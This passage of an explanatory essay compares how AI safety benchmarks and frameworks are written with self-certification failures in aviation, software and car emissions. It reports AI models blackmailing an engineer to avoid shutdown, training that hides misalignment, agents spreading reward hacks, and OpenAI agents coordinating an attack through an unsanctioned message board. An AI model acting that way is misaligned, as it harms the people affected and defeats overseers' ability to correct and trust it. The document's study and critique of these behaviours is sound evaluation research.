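A pass rate counts every failure equally, so a model that insults one user scores the same as a model that helps one user plan an attack. Yu and colleagues recommend weighting failures by severity and by how often users encounter them. Nearly all the benchmarks (198) include some acknowledgment of uncertainty, but typically in a disclaimer.

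Yu and colleagues also turned their recommendations into a 37-item checklist and applied it to AIR 2024, whose authors drew its risk categories from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies. The benchmark fully met 7 items, partly met 15 and missed 15. It scored well for explanations of whose values it used and which risks earlier benchmarks had missed, but badly for identifying new risks. The checklist reflects its authors' view of a good benchmark, so a low score on it is weaker evidence than a demonstrated failure.

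### Neglect, or only what is ready to measure?

Yu and colleagues describe the concentration on known risks as a structural blind spot. The figure of two benchmarks in 210 is largely due to the format, because an author has to write a benchmark's scoring rule before the test starts and can't write one for a failure nobody has imagined. People look for unforeseen failures in other ways, such as open-ended attacks on a model, audits and incident investigations. The search would have missed most of that work because it required the word "benchmark".

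The categories also change with time. One of the two exceptions, a study by Perez and colleagues, used language models to write test questions and found sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Other researchers were soon testing for sycophancy routinely. Yu and colleagues record the study as a fixed set of single questions, so the exploration happened while Perez and colleagues were writing it. A field could explore a great deal in this way and still publish mostly tests of known risks.

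Some of the boundaries are uncertain too. InjecAgent and AgentDojo both test whether an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in material it reads. Yu and colleagues class InjecAgent as a test of known risks with preset triggers, and AgentDojo as a test for new forms. That may be right, since AgentDojo's creators describe it as a dynamic environment, but someone else could reasonably group the two together.

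Stopping when no new patterns appear works well for finding every kind of practice but poorly for estimating how common each one is. Yu and colleagues call the counts "indicative trends rather than precise measurements", which seems fair. The counts also don't measure how much work went into each benchmark or how many developers use it.

Other rows are harder to excuse. An author can state which risks a benchmark leaves out in a paragraph, and 138 of the 210 didn't do so explicitly. Of the 36 that grade severity, 22 give no principled reason for the grades. The five benchmarks on problems documented elsewhere are also telling. Researchers have long known how to measure distribution shift, in which a model does worse on data unlike its training data, so a lack of methods can't explain why so few safety benchmarks cover it. (The search might have missed some robustness benchmarks whose abstracts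 used none of its safety terms.)

The survey therefore supports a fairly narrow claim about drift, that most authors said little about what their score omits. As with the missing properties in verified software, an omission doesn't lower anyone's score, so authors face little pressure to mention it. The survey doesn't show that they avoided hazards they could have measured, except perhaps in cases like distribution shift.

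### Safety scores that follow capability

A benchmark can also cover a real hazard and still be a poor guide to progress on safety, if models improve on it simply by becoming more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, used their title's term for presenting general improvements as advances in safety. To find out which benchmarks allow this, they did the following:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common sense.
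2. They rescaled each test to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the tests on which the models differed most. This sum, their capability score, accounted for about 71 percent of the variation.
3. They ranked the same models on each safety benchmark, with higher scores meaning safer, and calculated the correlation between the safety and capability rankings.

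The capability score of model i is the sum of wⱼ × Bᵢⱼ over all 12 tests, where Bᵢⱼ is the model's rescaled score on test j and wⱼ is that test's weight. Of the listed models, Mixtral 8x22B scored highest, at 4.85, and a small Qwen model scored lowest, at −7.56.

A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one reverses the other. For comparison, the 12 ability tests had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.4 as low.

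| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Correct answers about long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| BBQ, when the story settles the answer | Answering correctly despite stereotypes | 0.77 |
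| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against other models | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| GCG | Resisting computer-generated text that tries to bypass safeguards | −0.28 |
| BBQ, when the story leaves the answer open | Not falling back on stereotypes | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
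| WMDP, biology section | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general capability. Correlations with training compute were broadly similar. The fraction depends on which benchmarks they included, and they left out areas without well-established ones. Some of the team had helped build HarmBench, which supplied the harmful requests for GCG and two other tests that they found to be largely independent of capability.

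The strongly negative result for WMDP is expected, because the benchmark counts certain knowledge as unsafe and more capable models know more. The sycophancy result is more informative because more capable models behaved worse, so general progress couldn't be expected to fix the problem.

Calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, shows how far the result can depend on the scoring rule. Ren and colleagues compared two measures on the same test. The Brier score had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy, while a direct measure of calibration error had one of 0.201. Let c be the model's stated confidence and p the share of answers given with that confidence that are correct. The Brier score is then the average of:

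(p − c)² + p × (1 − p)

The Brier score adds calibration error to a second term that shrinks as an accurate model becomes more accurate. Suppose one model is right 90 percent of the time and always says it is 90 percent sure. It is perfectly calibrated, so its score is 0 + 0.09 = 0.09. Another model is right 95 percent of the time but always says it is 75 percent sure. Its score is 0.04 + 0.0475 = 0.0875. Lower scores are better, so the second model ranks higher despite its worse calibration.

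Researchers who choose a benchmark like this can report progress whenever someone trains a better model. Ren and colleagues suggest that public relations and grant applications encourage this choice, but they don't measure either motive.

One objection is that a high correlation doesn't make an improvement worthless. If better models repeat fewer falsehoods, people who rely on them benefit, whatever the cause. Ren and colleagues reply that if a problem shrinks as models improve, safety researchers should work on problems that persist. That is good advice as long as the correlation holds for future models and the remaining failures are tolerable.

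Another objection is that correlations between models don't show what a safety technique does to a single model. A researcher can test that by comparing one model's scores before and after applying the technique. Ren and colleagues accept this in principle but think such norms are too weak. BBQ, for example, includes questions with a settled answer as a comparison for the ambiguous ones, but Ren and colleagues say Google DeepMind reported scores on the settled questions as a safety result.

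### Later checks on the capability link

Desai and colleagues partly confirm these findings with newer models. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour tended to correlate more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other benchmarks of the same kind. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was strongly negative, so more capable models scored as less safe. The overall findings held for models released before and after October 2024.

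Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks with the same stated subject often ranked models quite differently. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many correlations between benchmarks were close to zero or negative. They don't take this as proof of poor construction, because "bias" may cover several separate things. But a good result on one bias benchmark is little reason to expect a good result on another. Over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests, was an exception. Its benchmarks formed a distinct group, and models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often.

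Wang, Han and colleagues show that a benchmark's link with capability can depend on the scoring rule. R-Judge's F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but the share of safe records that a model recognised had a correlation of only 0.16. They also found that an apparent trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm disappeared when they tested more models. The correlation was −0.64 among seven models and 0.02 among 18. Ren and colleagues tested 26 models, which is a better sample, but related models aren't independent, so the smaller correlations they found may not mean much.

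*PropensityBench* (2025), which measures whether models tend to use dangerous abilities, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. It measures capability by LMArena rating, which comes from the same voting system that Ren and colleagues had classed as an alignment benchmark. One study can therefore treat the rating as evidence of safety while another uses it to measure capability as distinct from safety, which seems to support Ren and colleagues' complaint about loose definitions.

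These studies suggest that a benchmark's name is a poor guide to whether its scores track capability. Ren and colleagues propose that authors report this correlation, which is easy for anyone who has scores for enough models. Desai and colleagues have published a dataset that would help.

### Training on the test

Developers can also improve a score by training on cases that resemble the test. In 2025 Anthropic published a set of fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could blackmail an engineer, for example to avoid being shut down. Some of Anthropic's own models blackmailed the engineer. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to correct this.

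The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which a model declined to misbehave in similar dilemmas. This reduced misbehaviour across three tests, covering blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, from 22 to 15 percent. Training on transcripts in which the model also explained its ethical reasons reduced the rate to about 3 percent, and a larger set of these reduced it to about 1 percent.

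Training on test-like dilemmas nearly solved the problem as measured by the chosen test, but Kutasov and colleagues report that it did not reduce misalignment on separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of behaviour. They call the method risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had some of this training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. The two models also differ in other ways, so the controlled experiments are better evidence than this comparison.

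A different kind of training did carry over. Kutasov and colleagues wrote conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice. These look quite unlike the test, because the dilemma is the user's rather than the model's. Training on this set improved results on the test's dilemmas as much as the largest test-like set did, with about one twenty-eighth of the text, and the resulting model did best on an older version of the audit. A high score on a chosen test therefore doesn't show by itself whether the improvement is broad or narrow.

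Anthropic wrote the dilemmas, the training data and the audits, so it set its own safety specification at every stage. It still found the problem because it kept a second set of tests that it didn't train on. This protection depends on the quality of that second set. Kutasov and colleagues say that Opus 4.5's score of zero on the dilemmas doesn't guarantee safety, and that their audits can't rule out situations in which the model would take catastrophic action.

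### Hazards among many agents

The benchmarks in Yu and colleagues' survey mostly test one model in one exchange, but some of the most serious hazards of 2026 arose among agents working together. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments in which agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

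With the same weights, one OpenAI model broke the rules in 7 percent of cases when it worked alone and in 94 percent when it had seen an accepted cheat. A test of single agents would therefore be badly misleading. Vaid concludes that evaluators should let agents see the graded work of other agents.

These experiments don't show how often cheating spreads this way in practice. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rule in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so the effect isn't universal.

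Single-agent tests may still catch part of the problem. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that the OpenAI agents probably wouldn't have found the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. If so, testing each agent alone could have revealed that tendency, though not how far the group would take it. The foundation says it isn't yet clear how strong the spread is.

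Most benchmark authors can't fairly be blamed for missing this. Vaid describes the sharp rise in the use of agent groups as a development of 2026, and many of the benchmarks in the survey test older systems. LLMArena, though, the other of the two benchmarks that Yu and colleagues credit with looking for unforeseen risks, had already shown unexpected behaviour among several interacting agents. Difficulty is also becoming a weaker reason to test agents only one at a time, since Vaid, the study's only author, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, including networks of 256.

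## Safety claims written by the manufacturer in engineering and security certification

Software companies, aircraft makers and oil companies were writing the tests for their own products before AI developers were. They have done so for decades, usually with a regulator or customer watching. Official inquiries have examined some of the results far more closely than anyone has examined an AI benchmark.

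### Windows 2000 and the cooperative user

The Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. The vendor writes a "security target", which lists the product's security functions and the conditions the vendor assumes. A laboratory then checks the product against it. The vendor may also follow a "protection profile", a set of requirements that someone else, often a government agency, has written for a class of products such as operating systems. The result comes with an evaluation assurance level from EAL1 to EAL7. A higher level means the evaluators checked more thoroughly, but the requirements may be weak at any level.

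Windows 2000 earned a certificate at EAL4 in October 2002. Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows 2000 Achieves Common Criteria Security Certification* (2002) reports that this took Microsoft three years and millions of dollars. Microsoft wrote the security target, but it also chose to meet a profile by the US National Security Agency (NSA), the *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999). The NSA's assumptions about the computer's surroundings are remarkable:

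- Authorised users cooperate, in a benign environment.
- Administrators are not careless, negligent or hostile.
- Every other system the computer communicates with is under the same management and the same security policy.
- The hardware sits in premises that keep unauthorised people out.

The NSA warned that the profile was not meant to protect against "determined attempts by hostile and well funded attackers". The NSA derived the requirements from three organisational policies (only authorised users can access the system, they can see only what they need to know, and they are accountable for their actions), so the profile has no list of threats. It also has no requirements specific to networks, yet the validation report, available through the sec-certs database, describes Windows 2000 as a distributed operating system that supports virtual private networks.

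In August 2003, less than ten months after the certificate was issued, the Blaster worm spread across the internet through a flaw in a network service of Windows 2000 and Windows XP. The worm didn't contradict the certificate, because the evaluators had been told to assume conditions that excluded attacks from a hostile stranger's computer.

In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, restated the assumptions in plain English for customers. They shouldn't connect the computer to the internet, use e-mail, or install any software whose developer they don't trust completely. He argued that an assurance level is meaningless to a buyer who doesn't know the requirements behind it. He overstated part of his case when he wrote that an EAL4 rating gives no information about the quality of the software, since even the NSA's profile, which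 requires only EAL3, calls for independent testing. He was also developing a rival operating system. His main criticism is still sound, because it rests on the NSA's own description of the profile.

The weak profile Microsoft used was written by an outside body with no product to sell. Shapiro concedes that it was the most complete profile then standardised for operating systems, and Microsoft went one assurance level higher than it required. This makes the case a poor example of a vendor choosing an easy test.

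One reason may be that buyers didn't ask for more. In *Windows 2000 declared secure* (2002), a mailing-list discussion, Shapiro said the NSA had published no guidelines for higher-level evaluations because nobody wanted them. He also thought the people behind the Common Criteria feared that assurance would look impossibly difficult, and that this fear had led to "grade inflation" in how they described the levels.

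Jarvis (2004), in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, added that profiles were optional, took a lot of time and effort to write, and had not caught on the way their designers probably expected. Without one, a vendor could earn a certificate by meeting only its own list of requirements.

Governments later closed much of that gap. Under an agreement they revised in 2014, member countries generally recognise each other's certificates above EAL2 only if the product meets a "collaborative" protection profile, which government agencies, vendors and laboratories write together. US certifiers went further and now expect a product to match an approved profile exactly, so a vendor can't drop an awkward requirement.

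These profiles come with detailed test instructions so that different laboratories get the same result. That makes certificates easier to compare, but a group that has to agree on repeatable tests will probably find it easier to include a requirement such as "the device rejects an expired certificate" than "a skilled attacker can't get in". Joint authorship stops a single vendor from choosing the requirements alone, but they may still drift towards what a laboratory can check.

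### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The practice began in the nuclear industry in the 1950s, spread to railways, offshore oil and defence, and has recently reached AI companies. The regulator sets a broad goal and the company decides what argument to make, which gives the company more freedom than a checklist would.

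On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod with the serial number XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably reached a hot pipe in a part of the aircraft that had no fire suppression system and that the crew couldn't get to. The aircraft had a recent safety case, and *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, traced how it had failed:

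1. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, drew up the first two phases. It left 40 percent of the hazards "open" and 30 percent "unclassified". The fire hazard from the hot pipe, number H73, was in both groups.
2. At the handover meetings, BAE Systems gave the impression that the work was complete, and deliberately didn't disclose how many hazards remained.
3. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team failed to read the reports carefully and signed off the work. It later classed H73 as "tolerable".
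4. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, also signed off the work, without having read any of the reports.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. The safety case that was produced took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to his figures, quoted in the London Review of Books piece *Normalisation of Deviance*. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted responsibility for failings in how it applied its own procedures, and apologised.

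The Nimrod safety case listed the dangerous hazard and gave it a number, but nobody involved thought the case could conclude that the aircraft was unsafe. The Nimrod had flown for 30 years, and the people involved widely assumed that it was "safe anyway", so the safety case became a paperwork exercise.

In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that the crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base had no part in drawing up its safety case. They knew most about how the aircraft flew and leaked, and they were the ones who would die in a fire, but very few of them knew the safety case existed.

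Some of the faults he lists in military safety cases are also common in AI benchmarks. Authors gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, much as a pass rate counts every failure equally. Audits examined the process but not the substance. A former railway inspector had made the same complaint to an earlier inquiry into a rail crash at Ladbroke Grove in London, saying that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

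Haddon-Cave nevertheless called safety cases "invaluable". He wanted the armed forces and their regulator, rather than industry, to write them, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", because an author who sets out to describe risks has less reason to assume from the start that the system is safe.

### Does arguing for safety bias the author?

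In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson thought the problem was more fundamental than one bad example. Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had advised the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. After the spill, many people proposed safety cases as the remedy. She summarised her objections in a 2014 post to a system safety mailing list.

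The best-known problem is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Engineers asked to argue that their company's oil rig is safe will collect reasons why it's safe, and reviewers who read the argument may start to think the same way. She contrasted this with prescriptive regulation, in which the regulator tells the company what to do. In another post, she said that confirmation bias doesn't affect a company that must follow a specific process, because the company doesn't choose which evidence to present.

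Her practical objections are at least as strong. A regulator who has to judge any argument a company might make needs more expertise than one who enforces set rules. By her figures, Norway had about 100 highly trained staff for 105 offshore installations, and the UK had roughly as many inspectors as rigs, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500 installations, or one for every 58. She expected that using safety cases in the US would result in inadequate oversight. She also reported that some of the companies promoting them there hoped to escape existing procedures and write whatever they liked.

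Peter Wilkinson defended the safety case system in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He had helped develop the system and had spent ten years regulating oil rigs in the North Sea. He agreed that confirmation bias matters, and said this is exactly why the British and Australian systems rely on a regulator to challenge each safety case rigorously. He thought the Nimrod was a seriously flawed model for judging other safety cases. He also pointed out that Leveson gave no source for her claim that offshore oil and other industries with safety cases had much higher accident rates.

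Wilkinson's best argument is that prescription has a specification problem too. A rule book implies that whoever follows it will be safe, and somebody has to justify that claim. Rules work well for the US Navy's nuclear submarines, Leveson's favourite example, because one organisation runs a small number of similar vessels. Offshore platforms differ so much that no rule-writer could foresee all their hazards. According to a 2003 research review that Wilkinson quotes, some companies had not thought about their operations in such a structured way until they wrote a safety case.

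Wilkinson's and Leveson's positions are closer than they seem. Wilkinson would counter bias with well-paid, expert regulators, and Leveson complains that the US wouldn't hire enough of them. A government that can't afford strong reviewers should probably be wary of letting companies choose their own safety arguments.

Other defenders have tried to change how authors write the argument. *Eliminative Argumentation* (2015), by Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein at Carnegie Mellon University, proposes that authors list the reasons why each step might be wrong, which the method calls defeaters, and then try to eliminate them. There are three kinds, which we can illustrate with an imaginary claim that fuel in the Nimrod's hot bay wouldn't catch fire:

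- A doubt about the claim: fuel could overflow during refuelling and run onto the pipe.
- A doubt about the evidence: the insulation might have decayed since the last inspection.
- A doubt about the inference: 30 years without such a fire might have been luck.

Confidence grows as authors eliminate doubts, and any doubt that remains stays visible in the argument. This would have made it harder to overlook H73, which was left unresolved in reports that the signatories hadn't read properly. But the authors still choose which doubts to list. If a customer judged a case by the share of doubts eliminated, authors could raise that share by adding easy ones, which would be another example of drift. The method probably works best when people other than the authors can add doubts to the list.

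Nobody has good evidence on whether safety cases improve safety. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who are researchers in the field, accept in *Safety Cases* (2020) that the worry about confirmation bias is credible. They found very little serious research on whether money spent on safety cases would be better spent on other safety work, and they warn that the field risks a crisis of legitimacy. They add that most other safety methods lack such evidence too. A fair comparison would be hard to run because major accidents are rare and no two projects are alike.

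### How Boeing classified a flight control hazard

Leveson's strongest evidence was civil aviation, which has an excellent safety record and uses prescriptive rules. But manufacturers do much of the work of applying those rules. Under delegated certification, the FAA, the US regulator, authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to approve designs on its behalf. Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist, asked in the 2014 mailing-list debate why these engineers didn't suffer badly from confirmation bias if it was such a big problem.

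Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, after a faulty reading from a single sensor, a function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing had designed MCAS for high-speed turns and then extended it to low speeds, where it could move the stabiliser much further.

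An aircraft manufacturer has to list what could go wrong with each function and classify how bad it would be. The class determines how rare the failure must be:

- Major: no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours.
- Hazardous: no more than about once in 10 million flight hours.
- Catastrophic: no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and no single failure may cause it.

The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing had classed unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". That classification allowed a design that relied on one sensor, which a "catastrophic" classification would have ruled out. The Board also found that Boeing's simulator tests moved the stabiliser but didn't reproduce the sensor failure, which would have set off several alarms at once.

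The classification depended on an assumption about pilots. An international team of regulators explained it in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). FAA guidance for test flights commonly allows one second for a pilot to recognise a fault and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so the expected movement before the pilot responded was:

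0.27 × (1 + 3) = 1.08 degrees

A pilot should be able to correct that, but a single MCAS activation could move the stabiliser by as much as 2.5 degrees over about nine seconds, and MCAS could start again after the pilot had corrected it. The review team found no studies that supported the four-second figure, but did find some in which pilots took many seconds, and sometimes minutes, to recognise and respond to a fault. The guidance also described test pilots, who know which fault is coming.

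This is the same kind of weakness as the assumption of a gentle pilot in the collision avoidance proofs. Boeing's specification came from federal regulations, but Boeing supplied the model of human behaviour used to argue that its design met them.

The FAA could have objected, but it didn't know enough to do so. The review team found that the FAA had delegated a high percentage of the approvals to Boeing and had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS. Separate groups had each received only fragments of information about the function, and Boeing didn't consistently update its hazard assessment as the design changed. AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues* quotes the US Transportation Department's inspector general, who found that the FAA didn't completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The review team also heard of undue pressure on the Boeing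 employees who acted for the FAA, which partly answers Ladkin's question.

Most aviation authorities delegate, and the review team thought that the extent of delegation needn't compromise safety if the regulator stays engaged. Broken rules were not the main cause of the trouble. Boeing and the FAA followed the procedure for modified aircraft, which concentrates on changed parts and whatever those changes affect. The angle-of-attack sensor was the same as on the previous model, so its new role in triggering MCAS got too little attention. Some Boeing engineers described their work as meeting individual requirements, and didn't always seem to appreciate the safety reasons behind them. Leveson had hoped that a required process would protect against bias, but engineers could follow this one and still miss a catastrophic hazard.

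One aircraft doesn't negate the industry's safety record, which the review team put at one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide over five years.

### Car makers and a test they did not choose

A test imposed by government can also diverge from the hazard it is meant to measure, as the European test for car emissions did. From the 1990s until 2017, the European Union measured new cars' carbon dioxide emissions and fuel use on rollers in a laboratory, during a driving cycle of about 20 minutes. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, compared the official figures with records from more than a million cars on the road. In *From Laboratory to Road* (2017), it reported that real emissions were about 9 percent above the official figure for cars sold in 2001 and about 42 percent above it for those sold in 2016.

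The average official CO2 figure fell from about 170 grams per kilometre in 2001 to 118 in 2016, a drop of roughly 31 percent. If we add each year's gap between laboratory and road emissions, the figures become about 185 and 168 grams, a drop of 9 percent. The calculation is rough because the two sets of data cover slightly different cars, but it suggests that most of the apparent reduction occurred only in laboratory tests.

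Much of this was legal. The procedure had generous tolerances, and manufacturers learned to use them, for example by preparing test cars to roll with unusually little resistance. They also adopted technology such as automatic engine stopping, which saved more fuel in a test cycle with long idle periods than on most roads. The test had hardly changed, but it became a worse measure as EU limits and national taxes made more money depend on the result. This is an example of Goodhart's law, and it happened without manufacturers needing to write the specification themselves.

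A car manufacturer could seek approval in any EU country and paid the laboratory that did the testing, so a strict authority risked losing business to a lenient one. Buyers had little reason to complain, because in many countries a low official figure reduced the tax on their car.

Volkswagen went much further and broke the law. About 11 million of its diesel cars worldwide had software that detected laboratory tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the pollution controls fully only during those tests. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

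Researchers at West Virginia University, funded by the ICCT, discovered the problem by measuring emissions in a different way. They put portable equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, while the third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within it. US and Californian regulators then questioned Volkswagen for more than a year before it admitted the deception in September 2015. The affair has cost the company more than €30 billion.

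The EU introduced a more realistic laboratory cycle in 2017 and added a road test for nitrogen oxides, although at first a car could exceed the laboratory limit by 110 percent on the road and still pass. The new cycle reduced the gap between official and real-world carbon dioxide emissions, but the gap soon began to widen again. The ICCT used fuel logs kept by German drivers to estimate it at about 8 percent for cars from 2018 and 14 percent for those from 2022. New cars now carry a meter that records the fuel they burn. The European Commission used the first of these data, from cars registered in 2021, to calculate a gap of about 20 percent for petrol and diesel models. The meters make it possible to notice a widening gap within a year or two instead of after a decade.

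### Who writes, who may object and who bears the loss

| Case | Who wrote the claim or test | Who could object beforehand | Who bore the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 | The NSA wrote the profile; Microsoft chose it and wrote the security target | Evaluators, but only if the product didn't conform | Customers |
| Nimrod | BAE Systems, then the ministry's own team | The ministry and QinetiQ, which didn't read the reports properly | The crew |
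| 737 MAX | Boeing, under FAA rules | The FAA, which didn't fully understand MCAS | Passengers and crews, and later Boeing |
| European car tests | EU regulators | National authorities, which competed for the manufacturers' business | Drivers and people who breathed the exhaust, and later Volkswagen |

The table can't show how often each arrangement fails, because these are famous failures and inquiries rarely investigate a certification that went well. It does suggest that who writes the specification matters less than one might expect, since outsiders wrote two of the four and both were poor guides to the hazard. Builders also know their own systems, which is a good reason to let them write the first draft.

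The power to object distinguishes these cases better than nominal independence, which did little good. QinetiQ was independent but signed without reading. To object usefully, a reviewer needs enough knowledge to find the weak assumption and permission to dispute the specification itself. Common Criteria evaluators and emissions laboratories had the knowledge, but their job was to check conformance. The West Virginia researchers had no official role, but they succeeded because they could buy or borrow a car and measure it without asking the manufacturer. Since 2020, the European Commission has also been able to test cars already on the market, and it can fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 for each car that breaks the rules.

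Financial losses that come years later seem to be an unreliable deterrent. Boeing and Volkswagen each lost tens of billions, far more than an honest design would have cost, but the employees who made the decisions probably didn't expect to be caught or to cause a crash. Software vendors have even less to fear because their licences usually disclaim liability. Giving the people who face the physical danger a say costs little by comparison. A Nimrod engineer who had watched fuel drip near a hot pipe would have taken less than four years to decide whether hazard H73 was tolerable.

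## Risk thresholds that AI developers set for themselves

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer explains which dangers it will look for in its most capable models, how capable a model must be to count as dangerous, and what it will do about such a model. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by the AI governance research group GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. The frameworks began as voluntary promises. Some laws now require the largest developers to have one, but the developers still write it themselves.

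### How a framework works

The developer makes four choices:

1. It names the hazards it will track.
2. It sets a capability threshold for each hazard.
3. It chooses tests to show whether a model has reached the threshold.
4. It states which safeguards must then be in place.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches it if it can meaningfully help someone with basic technical training create a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI decides beforehand which scores on its automated tests suggest that a model may have reached the threshold. It describes these tests as proxies and can check their results with slower work such as laboratory studies. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, weighs the evidence and makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders can accept or reject.

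A model at the High level needs safeguards before release. A model at the next level, "Critical", also needs them during development, and OpenAI promised to halt development until it had specified those safeguards.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 companies' frameworks. All 12 cover accountability and how the company will update its policy. Nine cover how often to test, and eight give conditions for halting development. Only seven cover elicitation, the effort to draw out everything a model can do. Without it, a dangerous model could score below a threshold in testing.

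Companies can also set different thresholds for the same hazard. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's framework both cover AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's threshold is met if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automated research. OpenAI's Critical threshold is met if, for several months, a generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Each company also has an alternative test based on whether AI can do researchers' work. On pace alone, a tripling would cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's, although the two companies measure from different baselines.

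The gap between doubling the pace of AI progress and multiplying it by five is larger than it sounds because progress compounds. In Anthropic's example, AI development normally scales up 9-fold in a year, so a year at double the pace gives 9², or 81-fold. A year at five times the pace would give 9⁵, or about 59,000-fold. Neither company derives its figure from an estimate of how much harm would follow.

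### Which hazards each company includes

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "critical capability levels" as its thresholds. The table compares the three companies' current lists.

| Hazard | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Separate thresholds for known and novel weapons | Tracked | Included |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No threshold | Moved to research in 2025 | Included with chemical and biological weapons |
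| Cyberattacks | No separate threshold | Tracked | Included |
| Automated AI research | Included | Tracked | Included |
| Misaligned AI | Included | Mostly under research | Merged with AI research in 2026 |
| Manipulation or persuasion | No threshold | Dropped in 2025 | Added in 2025 |

A company may still work on a hazard that isn't in its framework. OpenAI, for example, handles persuasion through its usage rules and investigations of misuse. Anthropic says its policy covers only the catastrophic risks it prioritises most. But if a company sets no threshold for a hazard, it hasn't said when it must act on it.

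### Did the changes favour what can be measured?

Under its framework, OpenAI fully tracks a hazard only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A severe and plausible hazard that nobody can measure therefore doesn't qualify. The measurability requirement is the clearest example in the three frameworks of a rule that could produce drift.

OpenAI partly makes up for this with "research categories", hazards that it doesn't yet fully track but promises to study. They include long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance on tests, and a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown. OpenAI says it will develop better measurements and may fully track these hazards later. This is what a developer should do if it uses easy properties as a step toward harder ones, but the framework sets no deadline.

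The reasons for individual changes vary. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to its research categories partly because it can't fully study them without classified information, and partly because physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting nuclear material, make them hard to build. It dropped persuasion because, it said, the risks didn't meet its definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A gradual effect on public opinion would also be hard to measure, but OpenAI didn't give that as its reason.

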